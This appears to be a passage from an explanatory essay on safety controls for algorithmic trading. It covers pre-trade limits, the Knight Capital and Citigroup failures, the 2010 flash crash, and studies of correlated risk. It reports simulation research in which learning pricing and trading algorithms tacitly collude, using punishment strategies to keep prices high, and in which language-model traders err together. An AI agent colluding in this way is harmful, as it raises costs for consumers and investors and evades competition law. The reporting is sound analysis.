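Suppose each strategy's return varies by about 10 percentage points from year to year, and the back-test covers five years. The standard error of the average yearly return is then 10/√5, or about 4.5 percentage points.

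| Worthless strategies tested | Typical best result, in standard errors | Apparent return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 22% |

Real strategies are often variations on one idea, so trying 1,000 of them may be equivalent to trying only 100 independent ones, but software can try millions of strategies.

The firm can correct for this by raising the standard. If it wants at most a 5% chance that any of 1,000 worthless strategies will pass, it should require about 3.9 standard errors. This only works if it has counted every strategy it tried, including those its researchers quickly abandoned. An outsider who sees only one impressive chart cannot make the correction, because they don't know how many strategies the firm tried.

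Another remedy is to test the winning strategy on data that nobody used to choose it. But the return measured over a single extra year has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even a strategy that really earns 14% a year would probably come out only about 1.4 standard errors above zero, which is weak evidence. If the firm rejects that strategy and tests the next one on the same year, it is now using that year's data to choose a strategy.

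Past prices also don't change in response to the algorithm's orders, so a back-test may record the sale of a million shares at €50 each on an afternoon when buyers would have taken only 20,000 at that price.

These flaws are reasons to doubt that a strategy will make money. Even a back-test without them would be weak evidence of safety, because it runs the strategy but leaves out most of the systems that send the orders. The two best-documented failures of recent years, at Knight Capital and Citigroup, both began in those systems, and neither involved a bad forecast.

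### Changes, stress tests and the yearly self-assessment

A firm must test an algorithm again after every material change and record what the change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. ESMA's February 2026 briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Its examples include new ways of slicing orders, a new data supplier, a different threshold for the kill function, and retraining a machine-learning model.

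Some models recalibrate themselves so often that no single change looks material. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when typical order size changes by 10% or more, and its model recalibrates every night. If each recalibration raises the typical order by 1%, then after 60 trading days orders have grown by

1.01⁶⁰ − 1 ≈ 82%

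without triggering a test. The firm can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it tested instead of with yesterday's. In this example, it would then have to retest on the tenth day.

RTS 6 also requires a yearly stress test. The firm takes the highest number of messages it has handled in the past six months, doubles it, and checks that its systems can handle the load. If the busiest second in that period brought 3,000 messages, the firm tests with 6,000. It does the same with the volume of its trades. ESMA accepts that the trading volume test is harder, because it covers everything from generating an order to settling accounts, and asks only for reasonable assurance.

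Testing at twice the peak message rate checks capacity. It can reveal that a risk monitor falls behind when the market is busy, but not whether the algorithm makes sensible decisions in a crash. The simulations have to test that. The required rate also falls after a quiet period. If the next crisis brings 10,000 messages a second, systems that passed at 6,000 may still fail.

The stress test is part of the annual self-assessment, in which the firm reviews its algorithms, its controls and its compliance with EU trading law. The firm's risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article in the assessment and give reasons for its conclusions.

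The FCA found that these assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, but some contained outdated policies and some left out whole requirements, such as the training of compliance staff. After the review, it asked two firms for attestations (formal confirmations that improvements were under way), according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

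### Limits on single orders

Tests can miss faults, so RTS 6 also requires firms to check every order automatically before it reaches the market. These pre-trade controls do not depend on why the algorithm wants to trade. For the algorithm that sells 200 shares at a time, at about €50 each, a firm might set them like this:

| Control | Possible setting | A fault it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 3% of the latest price | A misplaced decimal point turns €50 into €5. |
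| Maximum order value | €50,000 | The algorithm sends its usual 200 shares of a company whose shares cost €900. |
| Maximum order volume | 1,000 shares | Someone enters the value of an order, €10,000, as the number of shares. |
| Maximum messages | 100 a second | The algorithm keeps placing and cancelling the same order. |
| Execution throttle | 100 child orders, after which a person has to switch the algorithm back on | The algorithm does not notice that it has finished. |

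ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot override it, even with a colleague's consent. The trader also may not split the order into smaller pieces to get round the block. In exceptional cases the firm can still send a blocked order, but only if the risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, which the trader can dismiss. ESMA recommends that dismissing it take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, because people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

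Setting the limits is harder than writing the code that enforces them. If a limit is too tight, it blocks legitimate orders on volatile days, when the firm most needs to trade. Staff will then want to raise it and may forget to lower it again.

Traders and a separate risk team must also watch the algorithms in real time. ESMA does not count the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders. The firm's software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. If necessary, the firm can then use its kill function to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders, or only those from one algorithm, trader or client.

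### Limits on the total

An algorithm can do enormous damage with orders that are all small. If each order is worth at most *v*, and the algorithm sends at most *r* orders a second for *t* seconds, it can trade up to

*v* × *r* × *t*.

An algorithm that sends 100 orders a second, each capped at £50,000, can place up to £5 million of orders a second. In 45 minutes it can place up to £13.5 billion without any single order exceeding its limit.

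A real-time alert can leave an algorithm trading for much longer than an automatic limit would. An algorithm that trades £5 million a second will have traded £25 million by the time an alert appears after five seconds. If a person needs another minute to understand the alert and use the kill function, the total reaches £325 million. An automatic limit of £20 million on the total would stop the algorithm after four seconds.

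Firms therefore need limits at several levels. ESMA doesn't consider a limit on child orders enough, and expects firms also to limit the parent order and check the running total of its child orders. Each check catches a different fault. If the algorithm slices an order wrongly and sends 9,000 shares at once, the limit on child orders stops it. If somebody enters a parent order for a million shares instead of 10,000, every child order of 200 looks normal, and only the limit on the parent order stops it. If the parent order is correct but the algorithm keeps selling after it has sold all 10,000 shares, only the running total reveals the fault.

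A firm that runs many algorithms needs a limit for the whole firm as well as one for each algorithm. Without a firm-wide limit, forty algorithms with limits of £20 million each could trade £800 million together.

### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the findings of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

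The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that divided parent orders into child orders and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares already traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to a different part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

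In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated it. A technician then copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

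On 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, the first at about 8:01 a.m. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that a parent order was complete. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped them.

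Knight had a price limit that stopped orders more than 9.5% away from the market price, but it did not apply to these orders because they arrived before the market opened. Another part of Knight's systems registered that the 212 orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average rate, Knight would have exceeded the limit in about a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and was delayed when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from.

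While the router kept trading, engineers looked for the fault. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This left the old code on all eight, and Power Peg began to run on the other seven.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own. The difference between the two was only about $350 million, so a useful limit has to apply to their sum. The firm's loss was about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion. If the $2 million limit had automatically stopped the router, a loss of the same proportion would have been about $140,000, plus any losses from orders already on their way to the market.

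In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse or better prices than they would have otherwise.

### Knight's own verdict on its controls

US brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires automatic controls that keep a firm's total orders within a preset credit or capital limit and block wrong or duplicate orders. At least once a year, the firm must review the controls and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

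Knight had nominally done all of this. In 2011, its compliance department discussed the rule with the firm's traders and engineers and concluded that Knight complied. According to the SEC, they mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Like the safety case for a left turn that leaves out pedestrians, Knight's review omitted a hazard even though all its evidence was sound.

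Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices to the market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the causes of that mistake without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, a drafting error he did not notice.

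Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup

Ten years later, Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked, and they stopped about 94% of a mistaken order. The trader cancelled most of the rest, but the sales already made coincided with a sharp fall in European share prices (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered that figure in the order form's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the basket's value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, about 7,700 times the intended amount.

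At 08:56, a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which removed part of the basket. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all. A final window showed that the remaining basket was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The order went to an algorithm that divides up large orders according to the expected pattern of trading over the day.

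| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order form | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Blocks on arrival in the execution system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |

The trader cancelled the order at 09:10. In those 14 minutes, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to about 4% below its previous close within the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been much larger if the algorithm had sold faster, but it was set to spread its sales over the whole day.

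The main control missing from Citigroup's London desk was a hard block on the value of the whole basket, which the equivalent desk in New York had had since 2013. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each company's shares in a basket. That was about 12,000 times the intended order's average of about $166,000 per company, too high to catch an ordinary mistake, and 349 orders just below the limit could have added up to nearly $700 billion. A hard limit of $1 billion on the basket would have stopped the whole order and still allowed baskets 17 times the size the trader wanted.

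When markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, Citigroup had also raised the threshold of one of the controls that suspend live orders. Two years later, it had not reviewed whether the new level was still suitable.

Human monitoring worked less well than the automatic blocks. Eight minutes before the mistake, the team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own desks had handed over its duties, because of staff leave, to a desk that mainly watched clients' orders. That desk did not pass on any of the 284 alerts that the basket caused. A separate risk team's software filtered out all but eight of them. The team emailed the desk at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the order. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

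The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, added £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, this was the first case in which the PRA enforced its rules on algorithmic trading.

The crash also led to ESMA's guidance on hard and soft blocks, and to a 2024 review in which ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had such controls but applied them in different ways, some of which were not robust.

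### How much a firm has to understand

Engineers could explain the orders in both cases without special methods. Knight's router sent each order because an old function was active and it received no signal to stop, and Citigroup's algorithm was carrying out an instruction. Even if engineers had correctly explained every order, both firms would still have lacked the limit they needed.

Trading firms increasingly use programs that are harder to explain. ESMA reports that some firms generate trading signals with neural networks or generative AI, and that conventional algorithms then turn these signals into orders, often without human involvement. It expects firms to set pre-trade controls that cover every signal a model could produce. For example, if a model normally produces signals to sell between 1,000 and 20,000 shares but could in principle produce one to sell five million, the controls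 have to work for that signal too.

ESMA also states that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms are responsible for being able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It derives this from a modest requirement in RTS 6 that compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work. A compliance officer could meet that requirement by knowing what data a neural network uses, what it is supposed to do, when it tends to fail and which limits apply to it. The briefing does not clearly require firms to explain single decisions, such as why the network sold 200 shares at 14:05.

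Some firms lack even a general understanding of their algorithms. The FCA found that some compliance staff had too little technical knowledge to challenge the traders, and some did not properly understand the pre-trade controls. These controls are much simpler than the trading models, so opaque AI cannot explain why staff misunderstood them.

US guidance for banks focuses more on the model itself. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends "effective challenge", in which experts who are independent of the developers, and influential enough to force changes, look for weaknesses in a model. They check its design and compare its output with what happened, for example by back-testing. The guidance also mentions tests on data from outside the sample or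 from a later period. For some models, it describes measuring interpretability, or comparing the model with others, as more practical than examining the underlying theory.

The guidance would not have helped Knight much, even if Knight had been a large bank. Its definition of a model leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as the function that caused Knight's losses. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these are new and changing quickly. A bank that lets a language model choose its trades must therefore decide for itself which controls are appropriate. The guidance is not enforceable, though regulators can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

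India's rules on trading algorithms for retail investors depend on whether users can know how an algorithm works. The Securities and Exchange Board of India, the markets regulator, introduced this distinction in a February 2025 circular. An algorithm is a white box if its provider discloses the logic and others can replicate it. An example is an algorithm that sells equal amounts every minute. An algorithm is a black box if users do not know the logic and cannot replicate it. Providers of black boxes must register as research analysts and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If they change an algorithm's logic, they must register it again.

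This distinction depends more on secrecy than on complexity. Even a two-line algorithm is a black box if the provider keeps it secret. The rules help investors judge what they are buying, or at least make someone accountable for it, but they don't require an explanation of each order for either kind of algorithm.

### Why a trading firm can cap its losses and a carmaker cannot

If a firm lets an algorithm hold at most £20 million of ordinary shares, and pays for them without borrowing, it cannot lose more than £20 million on that holding, however strange the algorithm's reasons for buying. The firm still has to stop the algorithm from repeatedly losing money, selling, and buying again, which it can do by limiting the day's total loss.

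Nothing similar exists for a car in city traffic. The same turn of the wheel can be harmless on one street and fatal on another, so a limit on steering cannot make a bad driving system safe. A very low speed limit would work, which is why the EU can require automated valet parking to avoid every collision in its direction of travel, but a robotaxi has to keep up with traffic. Trading losses are also financial, so a firm can set aside money in advance to cover them.

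This makes it more reasonable for trading firms to certify themselves than it would be for carmakers. A firm that sets its limits badly loses its own money first, and Knight's owners had every reason to want better ones. But they still did not get them, and the firm's own reviewers had approved the controls. (US carmakers certify their vehicles themselves too, so the two industries differ less there than in Europe.)

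A cap on a firm's losses protects the firm better than it protects anyone else. Selling £20 million of shares in one of the largest companies is routine, but selling that much in a company whose shares normally trade at £1 million a day could sharply lower the price. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to adjust their risk limits to how easily each share trades. Limits on order size also do little to prevent spoofing, which can work with orders of ordinary size, so firms have to run separate software that searches their trading for signs of manipulation.

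Some limits on an algorithm's trades don't limit its losses. If the algorithm sells a borrowed share at £50 and the price rises to £200, the firm loses £150 on a £50 trade, and the price could go higher. Options trades can also lose a firm more than the amount traded.

The comparison with driving also assumes that stopping is safe. The kill function cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it does not undo completed trades. Knight still had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions when it stopped its router, and had to get rid of them.

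Stopping an algorithm partway through a trade can even create a risk, much as a robotaxi can by braking to a standstill halfway through a left turn. Suppose an algorithm buys £10 million of shares and is about to sell £10 million of futures, a position that gains value when the shares fall. If the firm uses the kill function between the two steps, it owns the shares unprotected. A 3% fall would then cost it £300,000, a loss it would have avoided if the algorithm had run for another second.

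Clients may suffer too. A pension fund that must raise cash by the end of the day needs its broker to keep selling, and other traders may depend on a market maker's quotes to find any price.

RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to test their shutdown arrangements every year. A sensible plan might be to stop opening new positions, complete any partial hedges, and sell the remaining positions slowly under a person's supervision. This requires working software and up-to-date records, and a fault serious enough to require a shutdown may have damaged both. The firm also needs other firms to trade with, and in a crash many of them may be shutting down their own algorithms at the same time.

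## When systems that are safe one by one cause harm together

Every demonstration of safety tests some systems and treats everything else as their surroundings. A trading firm tests its own systems and treats other traders as market conditions. A carmaker's simulator treats other cars as traffic. This works as long as the other systems behave independently of the one being tested, but less well if they react to it or all react to the same event in the same way.

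| Where the "whole" ends | Who can observe all of it | A harm that tests of the parts can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's trading systems | The firm | Many algorithms, each within its own limit, together lose more than the firm can afford. |
| One company's robotaxis | The company | Every car stops at the same time. |
| A financial market | Nobody while it is trading | Firms' algorithms set off one another's sales. |
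| A city's roads | Nobody | Two companies' cars block each other. |

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

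The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen since the morning from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which officials later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm sold 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

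Other firms' algorithms reacted, and the official report gives an understandable reason for each reaction:

| What happened | Why |
|---|---|
| High-frequency traders bought about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. | As a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand. |
| Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold shares. | E-minis had become cheap compared with the shares in the index. |
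| Many market makers' systems paused. | Their designers wanted people to check the situation after any extreme price move. |
| Small investors' stop-loss orders sold shares as prices fell. | The investors had set them up in advance to limit their losses. |

The 9% rule made matters worse because trading volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and volume rises to 30,000, the algorithm sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived. Something like this happened at 2:45, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

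At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though Waddell & Reed's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

Many individual shares kept falling because their market makers had withdrawn. Some sell orders met only "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers post when they must quote but do not want to trade. Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to an account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their pre-crash levels.

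Waddell & Reed could have set a price limit, so its own controls were part of the problem. The market makers' pauses, however, were safety features that worked as designed. Pausing protected each firm from false data and unknown dangers, but when many firms paused at once, almost no buyers were left.

### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that its sale of 75,000 contracts was disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said the sale was only about 1% of that day's trading. This comparison is misleading, because most of the day's 5.7 million contracts changed hands at other times. The official report puts net sales by all "fundamental" sellers, meaning those who were not just passing contracts on, at just over 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. The company's algorithm sold about 35,000 in that time.

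In 2015, the US government blamed a second person, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. Sarao later admitted to spoofing the E-mini market by placing large sell orders that he did not intend to carry out. *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (CFTC, 2016) reports that his main program's orders made up 20% to 29% of all waiting sell orders on 6 May. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steep fall began. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

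Aldrich and colleagues studied every order in the E-mini market that day, timed to the millisecond, and think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His orders were several price steps from the current price, and they found that orders that far away have almost no effect on later prices. They consider the official explanation consistent with the data. However, they cannot rule out that some firms' algorithms watched for such orders and withdrew because of them, since researchers have no access to those algorithms.

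Aldrich and colleagues also question why the crash ended. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the fall began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began marking them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they now knew which prices were out of date, rather than because of the five-second pause. They call this evidence preliminary.

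Two other studies are also called *The Flash Crash*. In one, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records that identify every trading account, and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. These traders and the E-mini's market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In the other, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the shares that first lost their link with other markets were also the first to crash.

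If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, an investigator who asked for explanations of the high-frequency traders' orders would have found nothing unusual. The traders' ordinary behaviour became dangerous because of what everyone else was doing.

### The arithmetic of shared behaviour

Algorithms do not have to set one another off to cause trouble together. They can simply make the same mistake. Suppose *n* firms each have losses with variance *s*², and the correlation between any two firms' losses is *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between firms, each of which is *rs*²:

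*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² = *ns*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the losses are independent, *r* is zero and only *ns*² remains. For 100 firms with a correlation of 0.3, the term in brackets is 30.7. Its square root is about 5.5, so the standard deviation of the total is about 5.5 times as large as it would be if the losses were independent.

Dividing *n* by the same term gives the number of independent firms that would spread risk equally well. If each of the 100 firms has daily losses with a standard deviation of £1 million, the results are:

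| Correlation between firms | Standard deviation of the total loss | Equivalent number of independent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 million | 100 |
| 0.01 | £14 million | 50 |
| 0.1 | £33 million | 9 |
| 0.3 | £55 million | 3 |
| 1 | £100 million | 1 |

Each firm's own risk is £1 million in every row. Even if all 100 firms measured that figure perfectly, a regulator who read their reports one at a time would not know which row described the market. With a correlation of 0.3, adding more firms wouldn't much reduce the standard deviation of the average loss per firm, which stays above about £550,000 however many firms there are.

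Estimating *r* from ordinary days can be misleading. If 100 funds use different strategies but all have a rule to sell everything when prices fall by 5% in a minute, their losses may be almost uncorrelated for years, until such a fall triggers the rule in all of them. The formula also leaves out the feedback between selling and falling prices, which would make each fund's losses larger.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

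Competing algorithms can also cause harm without any crash, by learning to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After each action it receives a profit π, finds itself in a new situation *s*′, and updates one entry:

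new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × best *Q* in *s*′]

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight given to future profits. If α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the old value and the best next value are both 100, and the profit is 12, the new value is 90 + 0.1 × (12 + 95) = 100.7. The algorithm usually chooses the action with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random.

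In the basic experiment, two such algorithms acted as rival firms, repeatedly setting prices at the same time, and could remember recent prices. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, each lasting until the algorithms' behaviour settled. The algorithms typically ended up charging somewhat less than a monopoly would but well above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. With three or four firms, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

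The punishments matter because high prices alone could just mean that the algorithms had failed to learn. Here, cutting the price was unprofitable because the other firm would retaliate.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the experiment to a simulated financial market. Several Q-learning algorithms receive information about an asset's true value and repeatedly trade on it. If one trades heavily, the price moves towards the true value and all the algorithms' profits shrink, so they earn more in total if they all trade cautiously. Other simulated investors trade at random or ignore news, and a market maker sets the price.

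The algorithms learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. One way they did this was to respond to a large price move by trading heavily themselves, a response much like the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. This happened in markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, where the last price showed fairly clearly whether anyone had traded heavily.

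In markets where prices were less informative, no such punishment was possible, but the algorithms still ended up trading cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose an algorithm trades heavily when random trades by others push the price the wrong way. It records a bad result and then avoids heavy trading, so it rarely gathers the data that would show the result was bad luck. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". It hurts other investors in the same way, since prices contain less information and trading costs more. Competition law mostly depends on evidence of an agreement, and the algorithms in these simulations made none.

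There are good reasons to doubt that real algorithms behave like this. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would take centuries for a shop that changed its prices daily. Newer methods learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used one that could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, or just over two days of US share trading at one round per second. But only 36% of Frick's simulations produced learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable.

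*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier results disappear when the simulation includes random noise, and that algorithms which explore more may collude less. Most of these experiments also involve a few similar algorithms learning together in a market with fixed rules. Real markets have many more traders, who use different methods and replace them often. The experiments show that collusion without an agreement is possible, but not how common it is.

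Explaining the algorithms' individual decisions would do little to reveal collusion. Q-learning is unusually transparent, since anyone can inspect its table of values and see that the algorithm chose the action with the highest value. That explanation is accurate, but it is the same whether the algorithm is competing or colluding. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to run both algorithms in a simulator, force one to cut its price, and observe how the other responds.

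### Traders built on similar language models

Firms that ask the same language model for trading advice may all get the same answer. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) collects evidence that different models also tend to make the same errors. In one study, ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 by the formula above. In another study, models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together in a simulated market, and the more capable models acted more alike.

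Acting alike is not always harmful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market with a market maker, traders who buy and sell at random, and traders that all use one family of language models. Prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. This happened with each model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. However, random traders are a weak baseline, and these models could tell fairly accurately how far the price was from the true value. Models that act alike correct prices when they are right, but push prices in the wrong direction together when they have all read the same false report.

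*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence on herding mixed. In Federal Reserve experiments, language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. But TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 artificial investors, produced bubbles as optimism spread among them. The survey found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. *Agentic Trading* (2026) also found no research on how large numbers of such agents affect a market, so nobody yet has a realistic value of *r* for them.

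### A fleet that stops all at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and many stopped and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

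According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cause was a precaution. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from the company that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at the same time that the requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

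Queues like this grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day they get five a minute, and no car waits long. If a power cut raises that to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are unanswered and the next car will wait 30 minutes. Testing a single car at a dark traffic light would not reveal this, because that car would get its answer at once.

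Average figures for each car can also hide the problem. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck 1% of the time. If they get stuck for unrelated reasons, about ten will be stuck at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If they always get stuck together, all 1,000 will be stuck for a total of three and a half days a year. Each car has the same record in both cases. Axios points out that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the emergency services.

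Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking one another. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that during the power cut, Waymo had its cars pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves. It then announced a software update for the whole fleet to make the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests. But if the update makes cars cross too readily at some kinds of junction, every car will share that fault, unless Waymo introduces the update in stages.

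Waymo can at least test for this kind of failure, because it runs the whole fleet. It could simulate 1,000 cars and a limited number of remote staff in a power cut, an earthquake or a mobile network failure, and put the results in its safety case. Once several companies have large fleets in the same city, no company will be able to simulate the others' cars accurately. A city or a national regulator could require each company to show how many of its cars could get stuck at once and how quickly it can clear them.

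### Who could show that a market is safe

No trading firm can do for a market what Waymo could do for its fleet, because firms keep their algorithms secret from one another. An exchange sees every order on its own systems but not orders placed elsewhere. Regulators can obtain records from many firms and exchanges, as the CFTC did after the flash crash, but these contain orders and trades, not the rules behind them. Since nobody can test the whole market in advance, authorities rely on safeguards that limit the damage and on exercises that cover parts of the market.

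A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. Like a firm's hard limits, it works without anyone knowing why prices moved. After the flash crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500. In March 2020, US exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the index fell by 7%.

A trading halt by an exchange stops both sides and gives buyers time to return, whereas the pauses that market makers built into their own systems in 2010 took away buyers while sellers carried on. But the halt has to cover every place where the asset trades, or the selling may move elsewhere. Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it begins. Circuit breakers do nothing about slow harm, such as collusion, or about firms that build up similar positions over several months.

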